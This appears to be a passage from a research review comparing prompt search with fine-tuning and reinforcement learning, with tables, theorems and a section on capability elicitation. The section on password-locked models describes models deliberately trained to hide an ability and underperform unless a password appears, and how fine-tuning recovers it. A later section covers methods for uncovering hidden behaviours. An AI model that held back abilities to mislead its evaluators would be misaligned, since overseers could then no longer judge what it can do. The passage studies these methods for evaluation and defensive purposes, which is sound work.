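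The HoVer-hard share is uncertain. The test set has 221 problems, and if all three scores come from a set of that size, the share could have a standard error of up to about 14 percentage points. The 19.7% is also the best checkpoint's score, so it may slightly overstate the effect of training. In a separate evaluation with eight replies per problem, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 16.4%. Using that figure instead would raise the share to 54%.

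A different prompt search might have changed these shares. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, wrote the prompts, and Qwen3-8B might not have found equally good ones by itself. But a longer search might have found better ones. Tiwari and colleagues tried a much larger search on HoVer-hard, but they don't report how well the new prompt worked with the original weights. They report only the score after subsequent reinforcement learning, which was 18.5%, compared with 18.7% after the ordinary search.

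Starting reinforcement learning from the searched prompt made almost no difference to the final score. The researchers conclude that training eventually teaches the model the same task knowledge that the prompt supplies. The two gains therefore overlap, but not completely, since searching for a prompt after training still raised the model's score from 38.1% to 39.3% on CodeIO and from 16.4% to 19.3% on HoVer-hard.

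### Optimising prompts and weights together

Alternating prompt optimization with reinforcement learning produced the highest scores. After every six weight updates, GEPA revised a small pool of prompts for the current model, and training continued on replies generated with all of these prompts. This beat reinforcement learning alone by 2.3 points on CodeIO and 3.2 on HoVer-hard.

The jointly trained models depend heavily on their prompts. On CodeIO, one scored 43.1% with the prompt from its training but only 25.1% without it, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 38.1% at about the same stage. On HoVer-hard, a jointly trained model scored 21.2% with its own prompt, 17.9% with a prompt optimised for the original model, and 11.6% with the original prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning would be better for a model that needs to work well on the bare question.

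Joint optimisation also needed less data, matching reinforcement learning's best score on both tasks in a third as many training steps. It used 51% fewer replies in total, even counting those used by GEPA. However, its steps took longer, at 329 seconds each on CodeIO compared with 163 for reinforcement learning.

The joint method reached the same accuracy while changing the model less, which seems to have helped the model learn new tasks. A model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning scored near 0% after further training on HoVer-hard. When the joint method was used for the mathematics training instead, further training on HoVer-hard worked about as well as it did on the original model.

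Almost all of the improvement in mathematics, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from updating the weights rather than from prompts. Tiwari and colleagues used a different starting model for mathematics because Qwen3-8B was already too good at the problems. The replacement followed instructions less reliably, and they think this is why prompts helped so little. The small effect of prompts may therefore be due more to the model than to mathematics.

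HoVer-hard was just as difficult for the larger Qwen3-32B, which started at 2.6% accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised this to 21.0% and joint optimisation to 22.3%. This experiment was shorter and has no reported score for prompt search alone.

### Prompt search beats reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, and found that prompts usually won.

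| | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | AIME 2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 54.9 |

GEPA scored an average of 6 points higher than reinforcement learning and needed less than a third of the 24,000 trials per task that reinforcement learning used. HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than nine tenths of the net lead. Reinforcement learning scored higher only on AIME, the smallest test.

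The share of the gap closed is almost useless for these results. On average it is 2.6, because GEPA gained 9.6 points and reinforcement learning only 3.7. On HotpotQA it is 20, because reinforcement learning gained a single point, and on IFBench it is meaningless, because reinforcement learning lowered the score. The small gains from reinforcement learning need an explanation.

### Why the two studies disagree

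The studies use the same starting model and prompt search and share an author, Lakshya Agrawal, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain any difference in their results. Their set-ups differ in several other ways.

| | Agrawal and colleagues | Tiwari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replies used for reinforcement learning | 24,000 per task | About 280,000 on CodeIO |
| Questions per training step | 4 | 32 |
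| Prompts in the system | One or several | One |
| Model that wrote the prompts | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 |
| Gain from reinforcement learning | 3.7 points on average | 17 to 19 points |

The amount of training is the most likely cause, though this is an inference, since neither study ran the other's tasks with both budgets. Tiwari and colleagues generated 256 replies per step on CodeIO and compared the methods after 1,100 steps. At that rate, 24,000 replies would cover about 94 steps. Agrawal and colleagues also had at most 150 training questions per task. On the tasks with 150, reinforcement learning used each question about 13 times, so the model had little variety to learn from.

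The structure of the tasks may also have favoured GEPA. The HoVer system uses two prompts to write search queries and two to summarise documents. Reinforcement learning had to improve all these steps using a score for the final result, while GEPA also received a list of the documents still missing after each stage. This fits GEPA's large leads on HotpotQA and HoVer and its mixed results on the two mathematics tests, which use one prompt each.

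But structure can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reduced the HoVer task to a single prompt, much like HoVer-hard, and reported a similar result. That experiment used full fine-tuning, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the results of the main experiments either. Their learning rate for LoRA was ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, in line with what Thinking Machines Lab found to work best.

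Prompt quality doesn't explain the difference between the two results, because Tiwari and colleagues had the stronger prompt writer and their prompts still did worse than training. The results are compatible if prompt search improves a model quickly and reinforcement learning overtakes it given enough questions and replies.

### Prompt search against preference training

In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) compared prompt search with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on two models and five benchmarks, including HotpotQA and IFBench. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

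| Average score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 19.4% | 41.4% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 40.0% |
| GEPA | 21.3% | 43.0% |
| Zhou and Cheng's best search | 22.8% | 45.7% |

Prompt search again did better than DPO, but the researchers put much more effort into it. For most tasks, DPO had 150 training questions with four sampled answers each. The researchers used the same DPO settings throughout and always kept the final checkpoint. Their own search had another 300 labelled questions for choosing the best prompt, and it tested 20 candidate prompts on all of them. They acknowledge that the experiment does not give the methods equal resources.

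DPO may also have had few useful examples. Four answers to a question give a clear preference only if some are better than others, and Llama-3.1-8B would have got all four wrong on many of the harder questions. The results show that a careful prompt search can beat the kind of brief, untuned training run that is common in practice, but they are weak evidence of what fine-tuning could achieve.

### Classifying text with GPT-4.1

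Fine-tuning did much better in Nowak, Figge and Häussler's *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025). The researchers had three sizes of GPT-4.1 sort app update notes into seven categories, such as new features, bug fixes and marketing. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 labelled notes and tested it on another 1,000.

They scored the models by F1. For one category, precision is the share of notes placed in it that belong there, and recall is the share of its notes that the model finds. F1 combines them:

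$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Macro F1 is the plain average over the categories, so a category with 11 notes counts as much as one with 400.

| Prompt | Nano | Nano, tuned | Mini | Mini, tuned | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.440 | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.720 | 0.657 | 0.715 |
| With solved examples | 0.445 | 0.650 | 0.621 | 0.724 | 0.658 | 0.739 |
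| "Let's think step by step" | 0.428 | 0.593 | 0.596 | 0.721 | 0.647 | 0.710 |
| With a reasoning procedure | 0.411 | 0.554 | 0.577 | 0.719 | 0.631 | 0.722 |
| With right and wrong reasoning | 0.341 | 0.649 | 0.603 | 0.729 | 0.671 | 0.748 |

With the original prompt, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Nano, the smallest model, from 0.440 to 0.710 and almost erased the differences between the three model sizes. The best alternative prompt closed only 2% of the gap to fine-tuning for Nano, 19% for Mini and 24% for GPT-4.1. These shares overstate the benefit of prompting, because each uses whichever of four prompts scored best on the test questions.

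However, the study tested few prompts and did not search for prompts automatically. The original prompt was also a strong starting point, because Nowak and colleagues had worked out the categories from the data, checked them with professional app developers and described each one in the prompt. The shares therefore measure what further prompting added to that original prompt.

The trigger sentence slightly lowered the scores of all three untuned models. This is weak evidence against reasoning, because the original prompt includes an instruction to reply only with a category number. If that instruction stayed in place, the models may have written no reasoning. On a second task, sorting app reviews into nine categories, the trigger sentence raised each untuned model's score by about 0.01.

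OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 0.684 on the update notes without fine-tuning, higher than any untuned GPT-4.1 model under any of these prompts. But it scored below all three tuned models under the original prompt, and reasoning models can use several hundred times as many tokens on such a task.

### Why new prompts hurt the tuned Nano

After fine-tuning, Nano did worse under every alternative prompt. The trigger sentence lowered its macro F1 from 0.710 to 0.593. Nowak and colleagues link the decline to the change from the training prompt, which is consistent with some fine-tuned models coming to depend on one wording.

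The decline probably affected very few answers. Weighted F1, which counts each category in proportion to its size, barely moved, from 0.865 to 0.858. The two rarest categories, privacy and marketing, have 15 and 11 of the 1,000 test notes. Under the original prompt, the tuned model had F1 scores of 0.538 and 0.375 on them. If both scores fell to zero and nothing else changed, macro F1 would drop by

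$$\frac{0.538+0.375}{7}\approx0.130,$$

while weighted F1 would drop by only about 0.012. The actual declines were 0.117 and 0.007, so most of the damage may come from the model no longer recognising a couple of dozen unusual notes. The researchers do not give separate scores for each category under the new prompts, so this remains an inference.

It would make sense for accuracy to drop first in the rare categories. The training notes had roughly the same mix of categories as the test notes, so the model trained on only about 30 examples of privacy updates and 22 of marketing. What it learned from so few examples could easily depend on the exact prompt.

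The larger tuned models worked better with new prompts, and some prompts raised their scores. Adding examples of right and wrong reasoning to the prompt raised the tuned GPT-4.1's score from 0.715 to 0.748. On the app reviews, the tuned Nano's score fell by at most 0.028 under a new prompt. A developer who tries new prompts on a tuned classifier should check the rare categories separately.

### Small trained classifiers on unfamiliar data

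A fine-tuned model can be more accurate than a prompted one on questions like those it trained on, yet much less accurate on others. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* tests this with models that classify user prompts as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained models with 400 million weights on about 29,000 labelled prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. They compared these models with Ministral 3 8B, which is about 20 times larger and received instructions but no extra training.

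The first three rows below give balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts. The ranges cover different versions of each model.

| Test | Trained 400M models | Prompted 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, new prompts | 78.0–84.6% | 76.8–78.9% |
| ToxicChat, real user prompts | 75.4–86.3% | 78.3–84.0% |
| WildJailbreak, including disguised harmful requests | 54.5–69.6% | 73.2–77.9% |
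| OR-Bench, harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 27.1–66.0% | 2.0–2.6% |

The small models matched or beat the large one on Aegis 2.0. Results on ToxicChat were mixed, and on the other two tests every trained model did much worse. The trained models flagged at least a quarter of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in OR-Bench, which would make them very irritating to use.

Adjusting how readily the models flag a prompt would not solve the problem. On all three outside tests, the trained models that gave a numerical score were worse than the 8B model at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones. With thresholds set so that they caught as many unsafe prompts as the 8B model, these models still flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless prompts on OR-Bench as it did.

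Training the models to give a reason after each verdict raised accuracy on WildJailbreak by 11 to 13 points. With LoRA, it also reduced the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model flagged, from 66.0% to 29.1%. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can't influence that verdict during use, so the benefit must come from training.

These results can't be used to calculate the share of the gap closed, because the prompted and trained models are different. The 8B model's advantage on unfamiliar prompts may come from its size or its earlier training, which could have included the test data. Before training, the 400M models scored no better than chance, so the researchers had no useful prompted version of the same model to compare. The experiment shows that a fair comparison should include questions from a second source, because the trained models look like the obvious choice on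 Aegis 2.0 alone.

### Medprompt and combined prompting methods

The best-known case for prompting over fine-tuning is Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023 in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues). For each medical question, Medprompt finds five similar questions with known answers and shows them to GPT-4 along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most frequent answer. With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, compared with an earlier 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine.

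The result showed that a general model with good prompting could beat a specialised one. Google had built Med-PaLM 2 from a different model, so the comparison did not establish that prompting GPT-4 works better than fine-tuning it. Medprompt was also not zero-shot, because its prompts contained solved examples.

A model trained to reason soon outscored prompted GPT-4. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored about 96% on MedQA with a simple prompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt tended to lower its score. Again, the models differ, so training in reasoning may not account for all of the improvement over GPT-4.

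Medprompt comes close to testing several prompting methods at once, since it combines written reasoning with a vote over altered versions of the question. But no published study appears to combine chain-of-thought, self-consistency and rephrasings on one model and compare the result with fine-tuning that same model on the same labels. Such a study would also need to take a vote over the fine-tuned model's answers, because extra samples can help both prompted and fine-tuned models.

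The 40% share on CodeIO might be higher if the prompted model's answer were chosen by a vote over several samples, because CodeIO answers are exact values. An ordinary vote would not work on HoVer-hard, where the answers are free-text search queries.

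## Why training can succeed where prompts have failed

On HoVer-hard, a prompt search raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 2.6% to 10.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 19.7%. There are three possible explanations for the remaining gap:

- No prompt would get the original model to 19.7%.
- Such a prompt exists, but no realistic search would find it.
- The search was poor, and a better one would have found such a prompt.

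When prompting fails, the experiment may be at fault for a poor search, or there may be a real limit because no effective prompt exists or none can be found. Scores alone don't show which is the case. Theorems give some information about which prompts exist. To learn about finding them, researchers have deliberately hidden abilities in models and measured what it takes to bring them out.

### Counting prompts

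With greedy decoding, a fixed model gives one reply to each question, so each prompt produces one complete set of answers. Suppose a test has 2,000 yes-or-no questions, which makes $2^{2000}$ possible answer keys. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different 100-token prompts is

$$100{,}000^{100}=10^{500}\approx 2^{1661}.$$

These prompts can produce at most $2^{1661}$ of the $2^{2000}$ keys, fewer than one in $10^{100}$. If somebody filled in the key by tossing a coin for each question, almost certainly no 100-token prompt would get every answer right, whatever the model.

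The argument is weaker than it looks, because it applies only to perfect scores and short prompts. An ideal model could space its $2^{1661}$ sets of answers so evenly that almost every answer key would match one of them on about 97% of the questions. A prompt of 121 tokens would remove the counting limit, and current models accept prompts of many thousands of tokens. Real models fall far short of what the count allows, since nothing in their training teaches them to decode an answer key from a string of tokens. A long prompt could list all 2,000 answers in plain words, but the model would then only be copying them.

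Capacity matters most for arbitrary facts. Suppose the questions ask whether each of 2,000 employees has a parking permit. The model cannot work this out, so the prompt has to supply about 2,000 bits, one for each employee. Fine-tuning has far more room, since a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 6 million bits.

If the questions instead ask whether each of 2,000 numbers is divisible by 7, the answers all follow from one rule. If the model can already apply that rule, the prompt only has to select it. Even if the model had a million skills, selecting one would take about 20 bits, which two tokens can carry. The number of bits required therefore gives no reason to expect prompts to fail to elicit a skill the model already has.

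*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the counting argument for prompts whose length grows more slowly than the length of the answer. For any transformer and any question, once the answer is long enough, there is always some answer that no such prompt can make likely. The limit also holds when the model samples its answers, because at most one answer can have a probability above 50% under a given prompt.

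### What theorems say about which prompts exist

Yu and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers, even if prompt length may grow as fast as any fixed polynomial in the length of the answers. This happens because attention takes weighted averages over the whole text, so a very long prompt leaves the question with little influence on the reply. Two questions of the same length that end in the same token then get almost the same output. Short prompts have the opposite problem, since their influence fades as the reply gets longer.

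This theorem holds only if answers can be of unlimited length. Yu and colleagues show that when answers have a maximum length and the questions are known in advance, it is possible to build a single transformer that will produce any chosen set of answers if given the right prompt. The incompleteness result therefore does not rule out reaching any particular score on a benchmark such as GSM8K by prompting.

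Other limits come from work on prompt tuning, which trains vectors to place before the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The vectors need not match real words, so prompt tuning can do everything a text prompt can and more. Any limit on what prompt tuning can do therefore also applies to text prompts.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, constructed two training examples that, under fairly mild assumptions, a one-layer transformer cannot fit with a prompt of any length. Both examples end in the same token. A prompt shifts the model's output for that token in the same direction in both examples, but the correct outputs require incompatible shifts. Changing the layer's weights avoids the problem because the layer can then treat the two examples differently. In an experiment, longer prompts stopped reducing the error after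 a certain point, whereas LoRA brought it below $10^{-10}$. The two-example proof does not cover real models, which have dozens of layers.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the number of arbitrary question-answer pairs a transformer can reliably memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. The proof covers transformers with any number of layers. Each model also has a ceiling beyond which a longer prompt does not help. Like the counting argument, this is a limit on supplying new facts.

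Some theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also built a transformer that, given the right tuned prompt, can approximate any function whose output changes at most a fixed number of times as fast as its input. They divide the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves finitely many functions, and number them. The prompt specifies which function the network looks up. Yu and colleagues cite another construction that is Turing-complete, meaning that with the right prompt it can carry out any computation a computer program can.

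These results are consistent with the limits because they rely on weights chosen to make a prompt work as an index or a program. A model trained on ordinary text has no such mechanism unless training happened to produce one. The constructions can also require prompts far too large to use. Meyer and colleagues calculated that one of them would need a prompt of size $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two short pairs, while the universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms.

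The theorems therefore support a limit on prompting mainly for tasks that consist of arbitrary facts. We cannot infer from them whether any prompt would let Qwen3-8B score 19.7% on HoVer-hard. That task depends on a skill, writing good search queries, so a better prompt may well exist.

### Why a good prompt can be hard to find

Even if a good prompt exists, there may be no quick way to find it. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a prompt of limited length can reach a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single question-answer pair. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For the proof, they constructed a transformer whose successful prompts correspond to solutions of a logic puzzle, so a fast method for finding prompts would also solve the puzzle quickly.

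The theorem describes the worst case, and ordinary models may be much easier to prompt. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in general, yet training usually works well, so the theorem alone can't explain why training beats prompting.

In practice, training also has more information to work with than a prompt search does. Training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, so it can improve billions of weights at once. A text prompt changes by whole tokens, and a search such as GEPA has to try new versions and score them. If no similar wording scores better, the search has little to guide it.

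The supply of labelled questions also limits prompt search, because a long search can pick a prompt that scored well on them by luck. Yu and colleagues show that the number of labelled questions needed to guarantee that a prompt's score will hold on new questions grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Their formula requires about 3.8 million questions to guarantee the score of every possible 100-token prompt to within 5 points. Practical searches need far fewer because they consider only a tiny, mostly sensible subset of these prompts, so they may miss an unusual prompt that works.

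### Abilities locked behind a password

To test whether fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompts miss, researchers need a model that certainly has the ability but does not show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They say a model exhibits an ability if it performs well under the prompt in use, and possesses it if it would perform well under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it must not supply the ability itself, for example by including a French-English dictionary.

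They made and tested the models as follows:

1. Collect good answers to a set of tasks, usually from a strong model fine-tuned for them.
2. Collect poor answers from a much weaker model.
3. Train the strong model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password and poor answers when it does not.
4. Try to recover the good answers without using the password, either by fine-tuning on demonstrations or by reinforcement learning.

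A working prompt exists by design, but someone who doesn't know the password is unlikely to find it. For example, a password of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have about $10^{47}$ possibilities. A nearly correct guess might also score no better than a bad one, in which case a prompt search couldn't use the scores to get closer to the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming, competition mathematics and explaining bugs in code. One solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice letter contains much less information than a full solution.

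Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, often even when they had different passwords. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance across the whole subject, but the effect was weaker between some MMLU subjects.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from the weaker Llama 7B, the locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden accuracy, however many answers they were trained on. An evaluator who has only weak demonstrations can therefore underestimate a strong model.

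Reinforcement learning worked if the locked model was sometimes right without the password. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which solves so few of the problems that there was little to reward. When the locked model produced random tokens, there were no correct answers to reward.

These experiments show that fine-tuning can recover an ability that an ordinary prompt does not bring out, but they do not measure how often a serious prompt search would fail. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor test of prompting methods because they made no special effort to prevent anyone from getting around the password.

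Naturally hidden abilities may also be harder to recover. The researchers created most of the locks by fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning may easily undo them. In a test on small models with 18 million weights, those trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later. That was still not much data, but the tasks were simple sequences of made-up functions.

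### Training on labels the model wrote itself

If fine-tuning uses no outside information about the correct answers, any improvement must come from information already in the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using Internal Coherence Maximization on tasks with two possible labels, such as judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

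The method looks for labels that make sense together. For each example, it asks how probable the model finds the label after reading all the other examples and their labels. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities to get a predictability score $\mathcal{P}$, counts the contradictions $\mathcal{I}$, and tries to maximise

$$U=\alpha\mathcal{P}-\mathcal{I},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Marking two different answers to the same problem as correct would count as a contradiction. Without this penalty, the search can settle on giving everything the same label, which is very predictable and useless.

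The search runs in five steps:

1. Give a few examples (typically eight) random labels.
2. Pick another example, and let the model choose its label after reading the examples labelled so far.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the changes if they raise $U$. If they lower it, keep them only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, returning to earlier examples to correct mistakes.

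Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models that had received no instruction training. The table compares accuracy using the models' own labels with accuracy using outside labels, which are the benchmark's correct answers for every dataset except Alpaca, where they come from human annotators.

| Task | Model's own labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
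| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On the first three tasks, the same models often scored no better than guessing zero-shot, even with a highly optimised prompt. A model could therefore score low with a carefully written prompt even if it had learned most of the answers.

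The original model wrote all the labels with its weights fixed, by reading other labelled examples in its prompt, so fine-tuning was not essential to bringing out this knowledge. Such prompts are not zero-shot, but their labels come from the model itself. The poor zero-shot results therefore reflect the zero-shot prompts more than a limit of the fixed model. The models might also have seen some of the benchmark answers in their original training, but the researchers could not check this.

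Training a model on its own labels fails when the model has no way to know what the user wants. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked a model which of two poems was better without telling it about the preference. Its accuracy was no better than guessing. A one-sentence prompt, "Prefer the poem that mentions the sun", could solve this task. For a simple rule like this, a prompt is the easiest way to give the model the information it lacks.

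*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why training on coherent answers works. Among labelings that fit the available evidence, the method favours those the pretrained model can describe most easily. A model trained on a huge amount of text has learned which patterns are common in the world, so labels that fit those patterns are more likely to be correct. The theory also suggests why the method can't teach a model an arbitrary preference, such as a liking for the sun.

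### Judging ability after a prompt fails

A long prompt search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than a low score under one prompt, and fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations can add much more. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some skill. If the model has it, a prompt search will reveal it 70% of the time. After the search fails, the probability that the model has the skill falls to

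$$\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5}\approx23\%.$$

Suppose that fine-tuning would reveal an existing skill 95% of the time, whether or not the prompt search had failed. If fine-tuning fails too, the probability that the model has the skill falls to about 1.5%. The true probability would usually be higher, because the two failures are often related. Weak demonstrations or faulty grading can spoil both tests.

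If a complex skill appears after fine-tuning on one or ten demonstrations, the model almost certainly had most of it already, and a better prompt might have brought it out. If accuracy climbs slowly over thousands of varied examples, the training may have taught the model something new or made a rare behaviour common.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a related test that restricts the number of trainable weights. The evaluator briefly fine-tunes a random fraction of the weights (typically for 100 steps) and divides the resulting score by the score from training all of them. Because some behaviours are easy for any model to learn, the evaluator repeats this on similar models that probably lack the behaviour. If the suspect model learns it with far fewer trainable weights than the others, it probably had the behaviour already.

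### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning rewards replies that the model has already produced, so it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the share of problems that models solved at least once in many samples, before and after training. If training had taught a model to solve new kinds of problem, that share should have risen.

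They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, one reply | Omni-MATH, coverage with 256 replies | MATH-500, one reply | MATH-500, coverage with 256 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
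| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Single-reply accuracy rose greatly, but coverage on Omni-MATH fell by 5 points. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. In several other models, and in programming and problems with images, the trained model again did better with a few samples, but the original model caught up or overtook it with tens or hundreds.

The trained models also solved few problems that the originals could not. On AIME 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in 1,024 tries. A version trained by another group solved 19, all among the 23. The loss of four problems could easily be chance, but the lack of new ones fits the other results. Training on a stronger model's solutions instead raised coverage at every number of samples. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning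 more reliable, while learning from a stronger model can add new reasoning.

Even if training only makes the model give correct answers it could already produce more often, prompting might not have achieved the same gain. When only one of 256 replies is correct, a user cannot identify it without a checker, and a majority vote will select it only if its answer is the most common. Making a correct answer common enough to appear in a single reply is therefore a real benefit of training.

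A better prompt might have reproduced part of the gain. The original models had received no instruction training and often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies to the zero-shot prompts. Yue and colleagues deliberately left out solved examples, which keeps the comparison simple but lowers the starting accuracy. A good deal of the jump from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH-500 in 150 steps probably came from learning to answer in the expected form.

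### Objections to the coverage test

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, especially with hundreds of tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a reply only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, reinforcement learning improved results at every number of tries.

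Lucky guesses cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the original model's replies to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. They found the same for five of six hard AIME problems. The pattern also held in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible. But they checked few problems by hand, so counting correct answers could still give different results from counting sound solutions on hard mathematics.

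Another problem is that 256 samples cannot distinguish an impossible answer from a rare one. A language model gives every possible reply some probability, so strictly speaking, training never makes an impossible answer possible. In practice, a correct answer that comes up once in a million tries is out of reach, while one that comes up once in 256 is borderline. A model with exactly a 1-in-256 chance of solving a problem has about a 37% chance of failing all 256 tries. Some problems will therefore seem newly solved or forgotten even if training changed nothing.

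Small changes after training are hard to interpret. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on five mathematics benchmarks, with 256 samples per problem. On average, 5.4% of the problems were solved only by the trained model and 6.3% only by the original. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes their figures by more than 3 points. On MATH-500, the corresponding figures were 1.8% and 0.6%.

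The gains on easier questions look more clearly like improved reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 GSM8K problems that the same kind of model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples, though a single sample was right 23.5% of the time. In a small test on Qwen3-14B, *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise found that the trained model led by about 5 points with 4 to 16 samples but fell behind with 64.

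### Evidence that training can add something new

Reinforcement learning seems to add more when a task requires a new combination of skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned to apply simple functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately, without seeing examples that combined them, as in $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions, and this skill carried over to new settings.

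Longer training may also matter. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts Yue and colleagues' findings with those of ProRL, whose researchers argue that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve problems it could not solve before, even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a model with 1.5 billion weights by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The large gain on puzzles hints that the model may have learned to solve new problems, but average scores cannot show whether the correct answers were new or had merely been rare.

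*KARL* (2026) reports that, on tasks where a model searches for information over many steps, the trained model did better in two attempts than the original did in sixteen. This is a much larger improvement in coverage than Yue and colleagues saw. However, sixteen attempts may be too few for the original model to catch up, since it often needed tens or hundreds in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

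Evidence from a model's internal features is also open to interpretation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features linked to reasoning that were not noticeably active early in training but became active later. The researchers take this as direct evidence of new reasoning behaviour. The finding fits that view, but prompts not used in the study might have activated the same features early in training.

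Qu explains much of the disagreement by asking what the original model can already do:

- If it sometimes produces complete correct solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more common.
- If it can do each step but rarely puts the steps together, reinforcement learning may teach the combination, provided that some attempts succeed.
- If it cannot do some of the steps, it probably needs demonstrations or other training first.

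In tests on three small models, some models that had mastered every step still did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. After a modest amount of training on examples that combined the steps, reinforcement learning led to large gains.

A larger experiment supports the idea that outside help can get reinforcement learning started. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 replies to each training problem to find the limit of what a model could solve. They chose ten problems that it solved only after many tries and ten that were slightly too hard for it, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to these, and then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. They repeated the process three times. Across five models, the share of mathematics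 benchmark problems solved at least once in 256 samples rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

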